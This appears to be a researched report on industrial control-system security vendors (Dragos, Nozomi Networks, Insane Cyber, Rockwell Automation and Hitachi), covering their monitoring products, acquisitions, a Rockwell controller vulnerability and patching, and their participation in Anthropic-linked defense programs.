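Dragos leaves the final decision to the analyst and says people can check the basis of every recommendation. It also says customer data never leaves the customer's environment, but the white paper lists the Dragos Platform among the sources that send data to the company's central collection, which grows by more than five petabytes a day. Some of this data comes from Neighborhood Keeper, an optional network through which customers share anonymised information about threats. A utility that wants to keep its data on site has reason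 to ask exactly what the rest of the platform sends.

Dragos did not name the model behind EmberAI at launch, so there is no basis for assuming it is Claude. If Dragos wanted to add Claude, it might have to use a generally available model, because Anthropic's verification scheme does not yet let customers prompt less restricted models directly.

### Three acquisitions and a chief AI officer

Dragos has also been buying companies to cover equipment beyond the traditional control network. It calls this wider area "extended OT", meaning any system whose failure would affect a physical process, such as the ventilation that keeps a factory at the right temperature. On 1 June, Dragos (2026) announced the purchase of Phosphorus, which helps customers find and secure connected devices.

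The purchases of runZero and NetRise followed on 21 September. runZero's software combines an organisation's scattered records of its office, plant and cloud equipment (Hale, 2026, *Dragos Deals for NetRise, runZero*). This could help fill the gaps left by passive monitoring, since a device whose traffic never reaches a sensor may still appear in another department's records. According to Dragos's customer FAQ (2026), the software also covers systems visible from outside the organisation, so it might find a controller that someone has connected to the internet.

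NetRise examines the software inside a device. It can find outdated components and built-in passwords, which a list of makes and models would not reveal. This may become more useful as AI models find more flaws in open-source code. When a shared component has a flaw, a utility needs to know which of its devices contain that component, and manufacturers do not always publish that information. Dragos is still integrating both products into its platform, and customers can keep using other suppliers' tools.

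Along with these deals, Accenture, another founding partner, bought a majority stake that valued Dragos at $3.2 billion. Rockwell Automation has also invested in the company. Lee remains chief executive, and Dragos has promised to work with Accenture's competitors. The promise matters for the program because Deloitte, PwC and Booz Allen are also partners and may hesitate to share a customer's weaknesses with a company their rival controls. Dale Peterson, who writes about industrial security, finds Dragos's assurances more credible than most given after an acquisition, partly because Accenture did not buy the whole company.

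On 4 November, Dragos appointed Rob T. Lee as its first chief AI officer (Dragos, 2026). Rob T. Lee, who shares a name with the chief executive, spent more than 25 years at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, where he most recently led work on AI. He will advise customers on using AI safely in their plants, lead research and help AI developers understand OT. He argued that an AI agent's mistake is easier to reverse in an office network than in a water plant, so plants must decide early what a model is "allowed to touch". His work with AI developers could include the program, but Dragos did not mention the program or Anthropic in its announcement.

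### Free monitoring for small utilities

Dragos has run its Community Defense Program since December 2023 for small utilities that cannot afford a monitoring product. Dragos says the program gives free technology to American water, electricity and natural gas providers with less than $100 million in revenue. It opened to Canadian utilities in March 2025.

The revenue limit is high enough to include most small-town water utilities. If Dragos adds Claude-based features to its platform, the scheme could bring them to utilities that would never buy the product, but Dragos has announced no such plan. Its company history does not give the number of participants.

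Even when monitoring software is free, somebody has to install the sensors, investigate alerts and decide what to do. A waterworks with two employees may struggle to find the time, particularly at night. Since June 2022, Dragos has run OT-CERT, a free service that offers guidance, training and practice exercises to organisations that run industrial equipment. Dragos also uses OT-CERT to coordinate with manufacturers when its researchers find a flaw in their products. For a utility with very few staff, the guidance may be a more practical starting point than the software, since taking a PLC off the open internet does not require a monitoring system.

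## Nozomi Networks and Insane Cyber: monitoring networks and examining devices

Nozomi Networks, based in San Francisco, competes with Dragos in monitoring OT. It had 336 employees at the end of 2025 and earned about $102 million that year, up from $75 million in 2024, according to Mitsubishi Electric (2026), the Japanese equipment maker that now owns it. Insane Cyber, of San Antonio, Texas, is much younger and probably the smallest founding partner. Most of Nozomi's sensors stay in a plant permanently, while Insane Cyber also sells a kit that an investigator can carry in after something goes wrong.

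### Where Nozomi puts its sensors

Nozomi's main sensor, Guardian, monitors networks passively. GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker that offers Guardian to its customers, explains that the sensor plugs into a mirror port, a socket on a network switch that outputs a copy of the traffic. Guardian builds an inventory of each device's type, serial number and firmware version from the copied traffic. Nozomi Networks' *Guardian Administrator Guide* (2026) adds that Guardian matches these devices with the US government's public vulnerability database.

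A wired sensor receives nothing from a device that communicates only by radio. To monitor these devices, Nozomi sells Guardian Air, which covers frequencies from 800 to 5,895 MHz, including those used by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, cellular signals and several industrial protocols. Nozomi Networks' *Nozomi Guardian Air* lists unauthorized access points, fake cell towers and nearby drones among the things the sensor can detect. It also acknowledges that normal activity is hard to establish because wireless devices appear and disappear.

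Judging by the list of signals it monitors, Guardian Air might help a utility find a forgotten cellular modem like the ones attackers used in July 2026, but the sensor would have to be within radio range. A utility with dozens of remote pump stations would need many sensors, or someone to drive one from site to site.

Arc is software for endpoints such as engineering workstations. It looks for malware, tracks what users do and checks USB devices. For example, it looks for a USB device that presents itself as a keyboard or mouse but behaves suspiciously, which may mean it contains a hidden chip. Guardian could easily miss this, because the device can act on the workstation before anything unusual crosses the network.

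Arc Embedded runs inside the controller, so it is an exception to the rule that PLCs cannot run security software. Nozomi has to work with the manufacturer to adapt it to each controller family. Nozomi Networks' *Nozomi Arc Embedded* lists two families so far: Mitsubishi Electric's MELSEC iQ-R PLCs and a range of Schneider Electric remote terminal units, which are controllers built for distant sites.

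Arc Embedded reports changes to the controller's program, firmware and operating state. It also reads values from the valves, pumps and sensors connected to the controller, often over wiring that carries no ordinary network traffic. If someone plugs a laptop directly into a controller and changes its program, Guardian may not detect the change, but Arc Embedded can record it. Utilities with Rockwell controllers, the kind attackers locked staff out of in July, cannot yet use Arc Embedded.

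### How Guardian learns what is normal

Much of Nozomi's detection depends on a baseline, a record of how the plant usually behaves. A new Guardian sensor starts in learning mode and treats what it observes as normal. It builds two baselines, which an administrator can control separately.

The network baseline covers which devices exist, which of them communicate, the protocols they use and the function codes they send. The process baseline covers how variables, such as the level in a tank, behave. At a pump station, for example, Guardian might learn that the control server requests the tank level every 60 seconds and occasionally writes a new set point, and that the level stays between two and four metres.

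Guardian then moves to protection mode, in which it raises alerts about departures from the baseline. An administrator can switch the whole system at once, or each device and each part of the network can switch automatically after a set period. With the automatic option, a stable pump station can enter protection mode while Guardian is still learning a part of the plant where engineers are installing equipment. This avoids a flood of alerts triggered only because equipment is new.

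If an intruder is already active during the learning period, Guardian may record the intruder's traffic as normal. A utility therefore needs to compare the learned network with its own records before relying on it. A short learning period can also miss rare but legitimate events, such as an annual pump test, which will cause false alarms later.

Nozomi offers two levels of strictness. Under the default, Adaptive Learning, Guardian compares a change with the network as a whole, so it raises no alert if a plant adds a PLC similar to those it already has. The Strict setting compares each device with its own past behaviour, so it detects more changes but requires staff who know the plant well enough to keep the baseline up to date. Adaptive Learning is probably the only realistic choice for a small utility, but it may also miss an intruder whose device or messages resemble familiar ones.

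### How a deviation becomes an alert

Suppose an office reporting computer has only ever read values from a PLC, and an intruder uses it to write a new one. Guardian decodes the message and finds a function code that the two machines have not used together before. Nozomi Networks' *Alerts and Incidents Reference Guide* (2024) gives a nearly identical case as a reason for a "new function code" alert. The alert has a base risk of 6, which Guardian adjusts for the devices' reputation and whether they are already in the baseline.

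Guardian usually attaches a recording of the traffic to an alert. The recording comes from a temporary buffer, so on a busy network it may lack some earlier packets, but it always includes the packet that triggered the alert. Guardian can also group related alerts into an incident. An analyst then investigates and closes the alert as either an actual incident or a change to the baseline. If the analyst wrongly accepts the intruder's message as normal, Guardian may not raise an alert the next time.

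Other alerts do not need a baseline. Guardian has built-in checks for known malware, weak passwords and commands that are dangerous even when correctly formed, such as one that stops a PLC's program. It also checks whether messages follow the rules of their protocol, and customers can add their own checks.

The table gives some examples. Nozomi has four alert levels (Low, Medium, High and Paranoid), and each shows more types of alert than the one before.

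| Event | Base risk | Lowest level that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone transfers a file that may be malicious | 9 | Low |
| A new device appears on the network | 5 | Medium |
| Someone loads a changed program onto a controller | 6 | Medium |
| A computer that only read values begins to write them | 6 | High |
| A variable takes a value never seen before | 6 | High |
| A regular message departs from its usual timing | 8 | High |
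| Someone orders a controller's program to stop | 9 | High |

The default level is Medium, so if the 2024 classification still applies, a new installation would hide several of the alerts most relevant to an attack on a physical process, including the alert for an order to stop a controller. Guardian does not store hidden alerts unless they are part of an incident or an administrator changes a setting. Nozomi has a reasonable motive for hiding these alerts, since engineers stop and restart controllers during ordinary maintenance, and a small team may begin to ignore alerts if there are too many.

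The administrator can raise the level or set a particular type of alert to appear at every level. Nozomi recommends the High level for customers who know their network thoroughly and can consult a schedule of planned changes. The employees of a two-person waterworks may know its pumps very well but have no such schedule.

### Baselines and known attackers

Dragos puts more emphasis on the habits of attacker groups it has studied, a method with different weaknesses. A baseline requires no knowledge of the attacker, so it can reveal an intruder nobody has encountered before. This may become more valuable if AI leads newcomers to attack industrial systems, like the unknown person who tried to reach the controls of the Monterrey water utility. A baseline can also expose ordinary faults, such as a failing sensor that reports impossible values.

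But an alert about a deviation shows only that something has changed, and someone still has to work out whether the cause was an attacker, a contractor or a worn-out part. When a Dragos detection matches a known group, the analyst learns what that group tends to do next. Such a detection is also more likely than a deviation alert to catch an intruder who uses the plant's own engineering software much as engineers do, if someone has already studied the intruder's group.

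In practice each company uses both methods. Nozomi sends its sensors signatures of known threats and sells additional threat information from the security company Mandiant. A utility choosing between the two companies would do better to run both products on its own network for a few weeks than to compare the theories behind them, because it could count the false alarms and see whether its staff understood the real ones.

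### Nozomi's work with Anthropic

Nozomi Networks joined Project Glasswing in July 2026, three months after the project began. *Nozomi joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing on OT security* (Tarre, 2026) reported the news on 19 July. The company committed to using advanced AI models to find vulnerabilities "in our own platform", contributing to Anthropic's research, and sharing findings with other defenders.

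The first commitment most naturally means that Nozomi would search its own code, as Dragos did. Tarre's report can also be read to mean that Nozomi would use the models within its platform to find flaws in customers' equipment, a much larger task. Nozomi's announcement gives no results that would show which reading is right.

Searching its own code would be worthwhile in either case. A network sensor decodes every message it receives, including any an attacker has deliberately malformed, so a flaw in the decoding software could let the attacker into the sensor. A flaw in Arc Embedded could be worse because that software runs inside the controller.

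For the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, Nozomi Networks says it will draw on more than a decade of experience in OT security to help operators "use AI safely and effectively". This differs from searching for flaws. It might include advising a utility on which data to give a model or how to keep a model away from live controllers, but those examples are inferences.

Tarre writes that Nozomi has developed its own AI engine in-house since 2013, using data from thousands of industrial sites. Nozomi also describes Vantage IQ, its assistant for security teams, as private and company-trained. There is therefore no basis for assuming that Claude powers Vantage IQ or Guardian's alerts.

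Guardian can report either to Nozomi's cloud service, Vantage, or to a management console on the customer's premises. Claude normally runs in data centres, so a plant that keeps all its monitoring data on site could not have Claude examine that data without changing that policy.

### What Mitsubishi Electric's ownership means

Mitsubishi Electric owns all of Nozomi. It already held 7% when it agreed in September 2025 to buy the other 93% for $883 million (Mitsubishi Electric, 2025), which implies a value of about $950 million for the whole company. It completed the purchase on 28 January 2026.

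The new owner competes with Rockwell Automation in PLCs and, like Hitachi, sells energy and transport equipment. A Nozomi sensor collects detailed information about every manufacturer's devices in a plant, including their known flaws. A rival manufacturer may wonder whether that information will stay within Nozomi, and a utility may wonder whether Nozomi will support other companies' controllers as well as it supports its owner's.

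Nozomi has tried to answer these concerns. In *Nozomi Networks Enters Next Phase of Growth as Mitsubishi Electric Completes Acquisition* (2026), the company promises to operate independently, keep its product plans neutral between manufacturers and keep its leadership and staff. It also says its customers include seven of the ten largest utilities, so favouring Mitsubishi equipment would put a lot of existing business at risk.

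The best evidence for Nozomi's neutrality is that other manufacturers still work with it. GE Vernova lists Guardian among its products, and Schneider Electric has allowed Arc Embedded into one of its controller ranges. Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes equipment for power grids, has agreed to expand its partnership with Nozomi (Nozomi Networks). In 2025 Nozomi also formed or expanded a partnership with Hitachi Cyber, whose parent group is now a fellow founding partner. But some of these arrangements predate the completion of the acquisition, and manufacturers may wait for their contracts to expire before they reconsider.

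In one respect, Nozomi's promise is harder to rely on than the similar one from Dragos. Nozomi has no outside shareholders left to object if Mitsubishi Electric abandons the promise, whereas Accenture bought only a majority of Dragos.

Arc Embedded will probably be the clearest test of Nozomi's neutrality. A plant can attach Guardian to a network of Rockwell or Siemens controllers, but Nozomi needs the manufacturer's cooperation to put Arc Embedded inside them. The manufacturer has to give a Mitsubishi subsidiary access to technical details of a product that competes with Mitsubishi's. If more of Mitsubishi's rivals agree to this over the next few years, that will be much better evidence of neutrality than a press release.

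### Insane Cyber's software and portable kit

Dan Gunter founded Insane Cyber in 2020 and was still its chief executive when it raised $4.2 million in an early funding round. Paladin Capital Group (2024), the investment firm that led the round, announced it on 1 May 2024. An unnamed energy company from the Fortune 200, the 200 largest American companies by revenue, also invested. Insane Cyber works mainly for energy companies, data centres, government and the oil and gas industry, and it said at the time that several Fortune 200 companies used its software.

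That software, called Valkyrie, collects and automatically analyses network and host evidence. Network evidence is the copied traffic that Guardian and the Dragos Platform also use. Host evidence comes from the computers themselves and generally includes records of who logged in, which programs ran and which files changed. Paladin did not specify in its announcement which of these records Valkyrie collects.

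The two kinds of evidence complement each other. Network traffic might show that an engineering workstation sent a new program to a PLC at 2 a.m., and the workstation's records might show that someone had logged in remotely a few minutes earlier with a contractor's account. An investigator might need the traffic to realise that the PLC had changed, and would need the login record to know whose account to disable.

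Customers can run Valkyrie on dedicated hardware, as a virtual machine on an existing server, in the cloud, or in a mixture of these. The Cygnet Flyaway Kit puts the same software on rugged, portable equipment for incident response. Paladin says Insane Cyber wants to automate work that customers can otherwise get only from consultants, who can serve a limited number of sites at a time. The announcement doesn't include figures for how much time Valkyrie saves or how many attacks it has found, and Paladin, as an investor, can be expected to present the company favourably.

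Insane Cyber does not appear to have published anything about its role in the program or its use of Claude. An AI model could plausibly help Valkyrie by combining thousands of login records and network messages into a timeline that an investigator can check, though it is unknown whether Insane Cyber plans this. The kit would need a connection to the model, which an isolated plant may not allow.

### Investigating a plant with no sensors

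Portable equipment is important because most plants have no permanent monitoring. When a pump at such a plant behaves strangely, staff have no baseline or stored traffic to examine. They may replace a part, restart the PLC and never find out whether an attacker was responsible.

With a portable kit, an investigator can connect a sensor to the plant's network switch, gather records from the workstations and servers, and begin the analysis on site. This can be quicker than sending the data elsewhere, particularly from a remote pump station with a slow radio link. It also avoids giving outsiders a detailed description of the plant. Each site needs the equipment only briefly, so a state response team, which would have had plenty of work after the attacks of July 2026, could take one kit from one small utility to the next.

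Nozomi Networks, like Insane Cyber, has portable equipment. Its *Guardian sensors* describes the P550, a light desktop version of Guardian for audits, laboratory tests and other temporary work. As a Guardian model, the P550 analyses network traffic. An investigator who also wanted records from the workstations would need Arc or another tool.

That difference matters when the investigator arrives after an incident. A newly connected network sensor records only what happens from then on, so it cannot recover the command that stopped a pump the night before. It also has had no time to establish a baseline of normal activity. Workstations and servers may still hold records from before the incident, so they are often the better place to start.

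Those records can also be incomplete, because Windows computers overwrite old logs when their allotted space fills up, intruders can delete logs, and many older PLCs keep none at all. If the attacker reached a PLC directly through a cellular modem, as happened at many utilities in July, the engineering workstation may contain no trace of the attack. The investigator would then have to compare the program in the PLC with a trusted backup, if the utility had kept one.

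A short visit also cannot protect the plant after the investigator leaves. Its most lasting benefit may be the inventory, especially if it reveals a forgotten modem, because removing that modem would do more for a small waterworks than a second visit.

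## Rockwell Automation: the maker of the controllers

Rockwell Automation made the PLCs that attackers locked utility staff out of in July 2026. The company, based in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, sells Allen-Bradley controllers and the software that engineers use with them. In late 2025, it had about 26,000 employees and customers in more than 100 countries (Rockwell Automation, 2025). A monitoring company can detect when one of these controllers behaves abnormally, but it depends on Rockwell to fix the firmware.

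Rockwell appears to have published nothing about its role as a founding partner. It could plausibly contribute by fixing flaws in its own products and through the security services it sells to plants.

### What only the maker can do

A security company that examines a controller usually has only the firmware as sold, which is machine code and hard to read. Skilled researchers can still learn a lot from it, as Forescout did when it adapted an attack to a new PLC without the source code. Rockwell has the source code, the design documents and often the engineers who wrote them. It can trace a fault to a particular line of code and check whether its other products contain the same line.

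Rockwell can then write a patch and sign it. A digital signature is a code that the maker computes from the firmware with a secret key. A controller that checks signatures will reject firmware that anyone else has written or altered. This protects a plant from tampered updates, but it means that another company, such as Dragos, could not patch such a controller even if it knew what was wrong.

The patch also needs testing on real hardware, and Rockwell has every model available. *Rockwell Automation Joins DOE Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems Program*, from ExecutiveGov, reports that the company also agreed to submit components to Idaho National Laboratory, which looks for vulnerabilities in them. Rockwell was the sixth company to join this US government program, in March 2024.

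Customers also depend on the maker for warnings, since it knows best which versions contain a flaw. This gives the maker a lot of control over when a flaw becomes public, and it can decide not to fix flaws in old products.

### A controller flaw from discovery to repair

On 1 September 2026, Rockwell disclosed a flaw in its Logix controllers that it had found during routine internal testing. The affected controllers do not properly check the length of certain network messages, so a faulty message can stop a controller from running its program until someone switches the power off and on again. Rockwell Automation's advisory, *CompactLogix® 5380 / ControlLogix® 5580* (2026), lists four affected controller families. Two of them are safety controllers, which are meant to shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous.

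The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-9637 in the public catalogue that security teams use to identify vulnerabilities. Its severity score is 7.5 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the CVSS scoring system and 8.7 under version 4.0. An attacker could use the flaw to stop a controller, which is serious when the controller runs a pump, but not to steal data or change the controller's program.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9637* (2026) shows that Rockwell reserved the identifier on 26 May, 98 days before it published the advisory. That interval is only a rough guide to how long the repair took, because companies can reserve identifiers in batches, and several other Rockwell flaws disclosed on the same day have nearby numbers.

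Rockwell had reported the flaw to CISA, which included it in a bulletin on the day Rockwell published its advisory. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Rockwell Automation security advisory (AV26-869)* (2026) alerted Canadian organisations. Two days after the CISA bulletin, WaterISAC, which shares threat information among water utilities, passed the CISA notices on to its members (WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA ICS Advisories, Additional Alerts, Updates, and Bulletins* (2026)). Rockwell also published the advisory in a machine-readable format, so software can compare it with a plant's asset inventory.

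The advisory contradicted itself, marking the flaw as known to be exploited at the top of the page and as not exploited in the table below. The second version is almost certainly right. CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-9637* (2026) shows that CISA recorded no exploitation that day, and Antipov (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Регуляторы удивлены. В Rockwell нашли атаку на свои системы*. Under a system like Dragos', which gives priority to flaws that attackers already use, the error might have led a plant to install the patch during an emergency outage instead of the next planned one.

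Rockwell fixed the flaw in four versions of the firmware. A plant running version 34, 35 or 36 can install a small update within that version. A plant running version 33 or earlier has to move to version 37.011, according to 1898 & Co.'s *Denial-of-Service Vulnerability in Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers*. The larger upgrade will probably require more testing, so the plants that have gone longest without an update may face the most work.

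1898 & Co., a consultancy that sells OT security services, sets out what an operator should do next:

1. List every controller in the affected families with its exact firmware version, and treat any unknown version as affected.
2. Make sure there is a tested backup of each controller's program.
3. Schedule the update for a maintenance window, since it usually means taking the controller out of its normal running mode.
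4. Install the corrected firmware and, for a safety controller, check again that the safety functions work.

Under the security rules for the North American power grid, a utility has 35 days to evaluate a new patch. It must then install the patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk. For this patch, the 35 days ended on 6 October. The rule does not apply to water utilities, but 1898 & Co. advises them to record each unpatched controller as a risk with a time limit.

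Engineers use a Rockwell program called ControlFLASH to load new firmware onto controllers. *Rockwell Fixes ControlFLASH* (Hale, 2026) reports that in early September, Rockwell fixed a flaw in the program that could let an attacker run commands on the engineer's computer. A careful utility would therefore update ControlFLASH before using it on controllers.

These were among more than a dozen flaws that Rockwell patched at about the same time (Kovacs (2026), in *Rockwell Automation Patches Over a Dozen Vulnerabilities Across Products*). Two flaws in RSLinx Classic, software that connects Rockwell's applications to its controllers, scored 9.2, above the controller flaw's 8.7. But Antipov notes that staff can recover from an RSLinx crash by restarting the service, while a stopped controller at a remote pump station requires a visit. A utility that patched in order of score might therefore fix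 the less serious problem first.

### Joining Project Glasswing

Rockwell announced on 15 September 2026 that it had joined Project Glasswing, about three weeks before the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program began. It said its security teams had been given controlled access to Claude Mythos 5 and were exploring ways to find, validate, prioritize and fix vulnerabilities faster (Baystreet.ca, *Rockwell Joins Project Glasswing*). Rockwell appears to have published no results since then.

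Mythos will probably help Rockwell most in finding flaws, because Rockwell can give it source code that outside researchers lack. Confirming a suspected flaw is slower, since someone has to check it on a real controller. Testing a patch also takes time. The September fix covered four controller families and four firmware versions, so there were up to 16 combinations to test.

Nothing suggests that Mythos found the September flaw. Rockwell said the flaw was found in routine testing, and it had reserved its identifier in May, well before announcing that it had joined Glasswing.

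If Rockwell uses Mythos on controller firmware, it will test the model on the kind of code that directly runs pumps and motors. Its results could then be more informative than those from Dragos, which used Mythos on monitoring software that runs on servers. Hitachi, the program's other equipment maker, is also using Mythos to search the software it builds for infrastructure (Hitachi, 2026).

However, a faster search could create more work for customers. Each advisory alerts attackers as well as operators, and a plant that can stop its equipment only twice a year will fall behind if Rockwell releases urgent fixes every month. Rockwell could combine the less serious fixes into fewer releases, but then those flaws would stay unfixed for longer.

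If Anthropic's verification rules apply to the founding partners, Rockwell will need a second approval before its staff can use Mythos on behalf of customers.

### When a customer cannot install the fix

Many plants wait months or years for a suitable outage to install a patch, and it doesn't protect them until then. Rockwell had no simple way to fix the September flaw without new firmware, and it told customers who could not upgrade to follow its general security best practices.

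In practice these customers have to rely on compensating controls. 1898 & Co. recommends making affected controllers unreachable from the internet and using a firewall to limit which computers can send them messages. It also suggests monitoring for abnormal messages and rehearsing how to restart a stopped controller. A large electric utility may already do most of this, but a two-person waterworks probably does not.

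On the same day, Rockwell disclosed a flaw in all versions of the 1756-ENBT, a discontinued module that connects a controller to an Ethernet network. Rockwell will not patch the firmware. It recommends replacing the module with one of two newer ones, Antipov reports. Owners who do so will have to buy hardware and accept an outage, even though the old module may otherwise work well.

Better patching would probably have done little for many of the utilities attacked in July, whose controllers were exposed to the internet. Rockwell could make future models safer, for example by having them refuse remote changes until the owner sets a strong password. But plants rarely replace controllers, so such a change would take a long time to reach most plants.

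### SecureOT: security as a service

Rockwell also sells help to plants that cannot do this work themselves. In May 2025 it introduced a round-the-clock service for monitoring OT and responding to threats (Leonida, 2025, *Rockwell Releases Scalable and Adaptable OT Cybersecurity Solution*). On 12 November 2025 it launched SecureOT, a suite of software, advice and managed services.

The software, called the SecureOT Platform, shows a plant's staff which devices the plant has and helps them decide which vulnerabilities to address first. It covers equipment from other manufacturers as well as Rockwell's own. Rockwell's consultants can also assess a plant's security and help improve it. Staff at Rockwell's operations centre monitor customers' networks day and night and respond to incidents.

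Rockwell expanded the suite twice in 2026. In June it announced new assessment and managed services (Rockwell Automation (2026)). On 6 October, two days before Anthropic launched the program, it added Infrastructure Managed Services and a managed firewall service with the security company Fortinet, according to Baystreet.ca's *Rockwell Adds to Firewall Lineup*. The firewall service is probably the more useful addition for a plant that cannot patch, because a properly configured firewall can block access to a vulnerable controller. Rockwell customers may end up with firewalls from Fortinet, which is outside the program, rather than from its competitor Palo Alto Networks, another founding partner.

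There is little public evidence of how well SecureOT works. At the launch, Rockwell Automation described a power utility that could now monitor its remote substations and had met the grid security rules. It also described an energy company that had doubled its scores on a scale based on NIST's cybersecurity framework. It named neither customer and did not give the energy company's starting scores, so even the doubled scores may reflect weak security.

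In July 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced that Luminus, a Belgian energy company, had selected the SecureOT Platform. This is evidence that an energy company found the product worth buying, but it is too early to know whether it has made Luminus safer.

Rockwell calls SecureOT vendor-neutral, but Rockwell's ownership of it raises the same doubts as Mitsubishi Electric's ownership of Nozomi. A list of a plant's ageing Siemens controllers, for example, would also be useful to Rockwell's sales staff. The launch announcement does not explain whether Rockwell keeps its security and controller businesses separate.

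It is also a little awkward for Rockwell to charge for protection against weaknesses in equipment it sold. Much of the risk comes from how customers connect that equipment, and a plant may reasonably prefer help from the people who know the equipment best. But Rockwell announced neither prices nor a free version for small utilities when it launched SecureOT, while Dragos gives its software to small American and Canadian utilities for free.

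### Earlier ties to Dragos and CrowdStrike

In November 2021, long before the program, Rockwell Automation announced partnerships with two of the other founding partners, Dragos and CrowdStrike, and an investment in Dragos.

Rockwell and Dragos planned to offer faster incident response and a joint feed of threat information. Dragos would contribute its knowledge of attackers, and Rockwell its knowledge of the equipment and the industries that use it. Rockwell and CrowdStrike planned only to "examine initiatives" that combined Falcon, CrowdStrike's endpoint protection software, with Rockwell's installation and managed services. Falcon could protect the engineering workstation that programs a PLC, and Rockwell's staff would know when it was safe to install or update the software.

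It is unclear how much of this remains five years later. None of the three companies appears to have announced an end to the partnerships, but Rockwell did not mention Dragos or CrowdStrike in its SecureOT launch announcement. It is also unclear whether Rockwell kept its shares in Dragos after Accenture bought a majority stake in September 2026.

Rockwell's partnerships were not exclusive even in 2021, when it also listed Claroty, a competitor of Dragos, as a partner. Rockwell now has its own operations centre and response staff, so it may need Dragos less than it did then. A utility considering SecureOT would do well to ask whose investigators would respond to an attack, and whether they could use Dragos' threat information.

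## Hitachi: a builder of grid and rail systems

Hitachi, based in Tokyo, is the other equipment maker among the founding partners. It has about eleven times as many employees as Rockwell, and its revenue in the year to March 2026 was 10.6 trillion yen. A Rockwell PLC typically runs a pump or a production line, while some of Hitachi's software runs the control centre of an entire power grid. Unlike Rockwell, Hitachi has said what it will do in the program, though only in general terms.

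### The businesses that matter

Hitachi has four divisions: digital systems, energy, mobility and Connective Industries, which includes factory equipment. Its subsidiary Hitachi Energy makes transformers, high-voltage equipment and grid automation. Hitachi Energy (2025) claims that more than three billion people depend on its technology. In March, Hitachi (2026) announced an order from Chubu Electric Power Grid for 550-kilovolt switchgear, the equipment that connects and disconnects high-voltage lines.

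The mobility division supplies trains and railway signalling. A signalling system tracks where trains are and prevents staff from sending two of them onto conflicting routes. These systems normally stop trains when something fails, so an attack would be more likely to cause delays than a collision.

Railways also need substations to power their trains. Hitachi's *Introduction of a full digital substation system* describes a design for the railway company JR East in which messages on a shared network replace many separate signal wires. This digital design needs about 90% less cable, but an intruder on the network may be able to send a false command without touching the wiring. JR East planned to convert one substation, at Koiwa, in stages between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2027, so even an owner that wants new equipment may take years to install it.

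For energy, transport and industry, Hitachi also sells a family of AI products called HMAX. One use is planning the maintenance of equipment.

Hitachi mostly builds systems for operators and rarely runs them itself. A possible exception is a large grid battery in Kumamoto Prefecture. In February, Hitachi agreed to help KS Energy develop and operate it (Hitachi, 2026).

### How a control centre runs a grid

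A power grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use at each moment. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. Equipment can malfunction if the frequency does not stay constant, according to a Hitachi announcement on ACN Newswire.

Hitachi Energy's main product for this work is Network Manager. It includes a SCADA system for the grid's substations. Other programs use the readings from that system to help dispatchers, the control-room staff who run the grid. Hitachi Energy's *Network Manager Energy Management System (EMS)* covers the version for high-voltage transmission grids. Together with frequency control, its functions fit into a cycle:

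1. The software forecasts demand and the output of generators, and planners decide which power stations to start or stop.
2. A program called a state estimator uses a mathematical model of the grid to find the voltages and power flows that best fit all the readings. This fills gaps where there are no meters and can expose a faulty one.
3. Frequency control adjusts the output of power stations as demand changes.
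4. Security analysis simulates possible failures, such as the loss of a line, and checks whether the remaining equipment would exceed its limits.

Suppose a crew needs to repair a power line. The dispatcher first simulates the grid without that line. If another line would overload, the dispatcher can have power stations change their output or can reroute the power. The dispatcher then sends commands to open the circuit breakers at both ends of the line. The SCADA system carries the commands to the substations and shows when the breakers have opened.

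An intruder with a dispatcher's access could open the same breakers to cause a blackout. The state estimator offers some protection against falsified readings, because a single false reading is usually inconsistent with those around it, but the estimator may miss a set of false readings that are consistent with each other.

Control centres are difficult to modernise. Moulin (2026), in *Command complexity. Power control*, writes that replacing a whole system can take years and put operations at risk. Moulin, who heads strategy for Hitachi Energy's control software, recommends gradual upgrades instead. Recent upgrades let authorized staff use Network Manager through a web browser outside the control room and let other companies' programs exchange data with it. These features save time but give attackers more possible ways in.

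Hitachi Energy also has an AI assistant that combines alarms, measurements and calculations to help dispatchers decide what to do next. Moulin stresses that people stay in control, although the company lists a move towards autonomous operation among its stated aims. Moulin does not name the model behind the assistant, so it may not be Claude.

### One system for nine Japanese grid companies

The largest single use of Network Manager may be in Japan, where Hitachi won an order to build a shared dispatching system for the whole country except Okinawa (Hitachi, 2023). Until then, each regional grid company had developed its own, according to Enlit. The new system will plan when power stations nationwide start and stop and control frequency across regions, which no Japanese system had done before. It should also make it easier to use the cheapest available power stations, wherever they are.

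Hitachi Energy's *Network Control* describes nine Japanese companies as already running nationwide dispatching on its software. That seems premature, because the system was still in development in March 2026, when an industry body reported that the basic design had been finished only in November 2025 (Transmission and Distribution Grid Council's *次期中給システム開発に関する検討状況* (2026)).

Because all nine companies share one system, Hitachi can repair a flaw once for all of them, but an attacker who finds it first may be able to use it against any of them. Hitachi Hyoron, the company's technical journal, describes a backup control centre that Hitachi supplied in Okinawa, where a single centre had managed everything from power station output to local substations since 1983. A backup site helps after an earthquake or a fire, but it helps less against an attacker if both sites run the same vulnerable software.

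The months before the national system goes into operation are an unusually good time to search its code for vulnerabilities with an AI model, because Hitachi can change the code without interrupting anyone's electricity. Hitachi has not announced whether it is running such a search.

### From business partner to founding partner

Hitachi (2026) announced a strategic partnership with Anthropic on 19 May. Much of it concerns Hitachi's own use of AI. The company plans to deploy AI models, including Claude, across the work of all its employees and to train about 100,000 of them as "AI professionals". A new Frontier AI Deployment Center will start with about 100 experts from both companies and may grow to 300. Hitachi will also add Claude to HMAX so maintenance staff can ask about equipment in ordinary language.

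Under the security part of the agreement, Hitachi's specialist cybersecurity organisation, the Cyber Center of Excellence, will work with Anthropic on detecting and responding to threats against banks, transport and power grids.

Hitachi joined Project Glasswing the following month. Its website dates the announcement 5 June, while a newswire copy is dated 8 June. Through the project, the Cyber Center of Excellence uses Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities in software that Hitachi builds and maintains for infrastructure, including energy systems.

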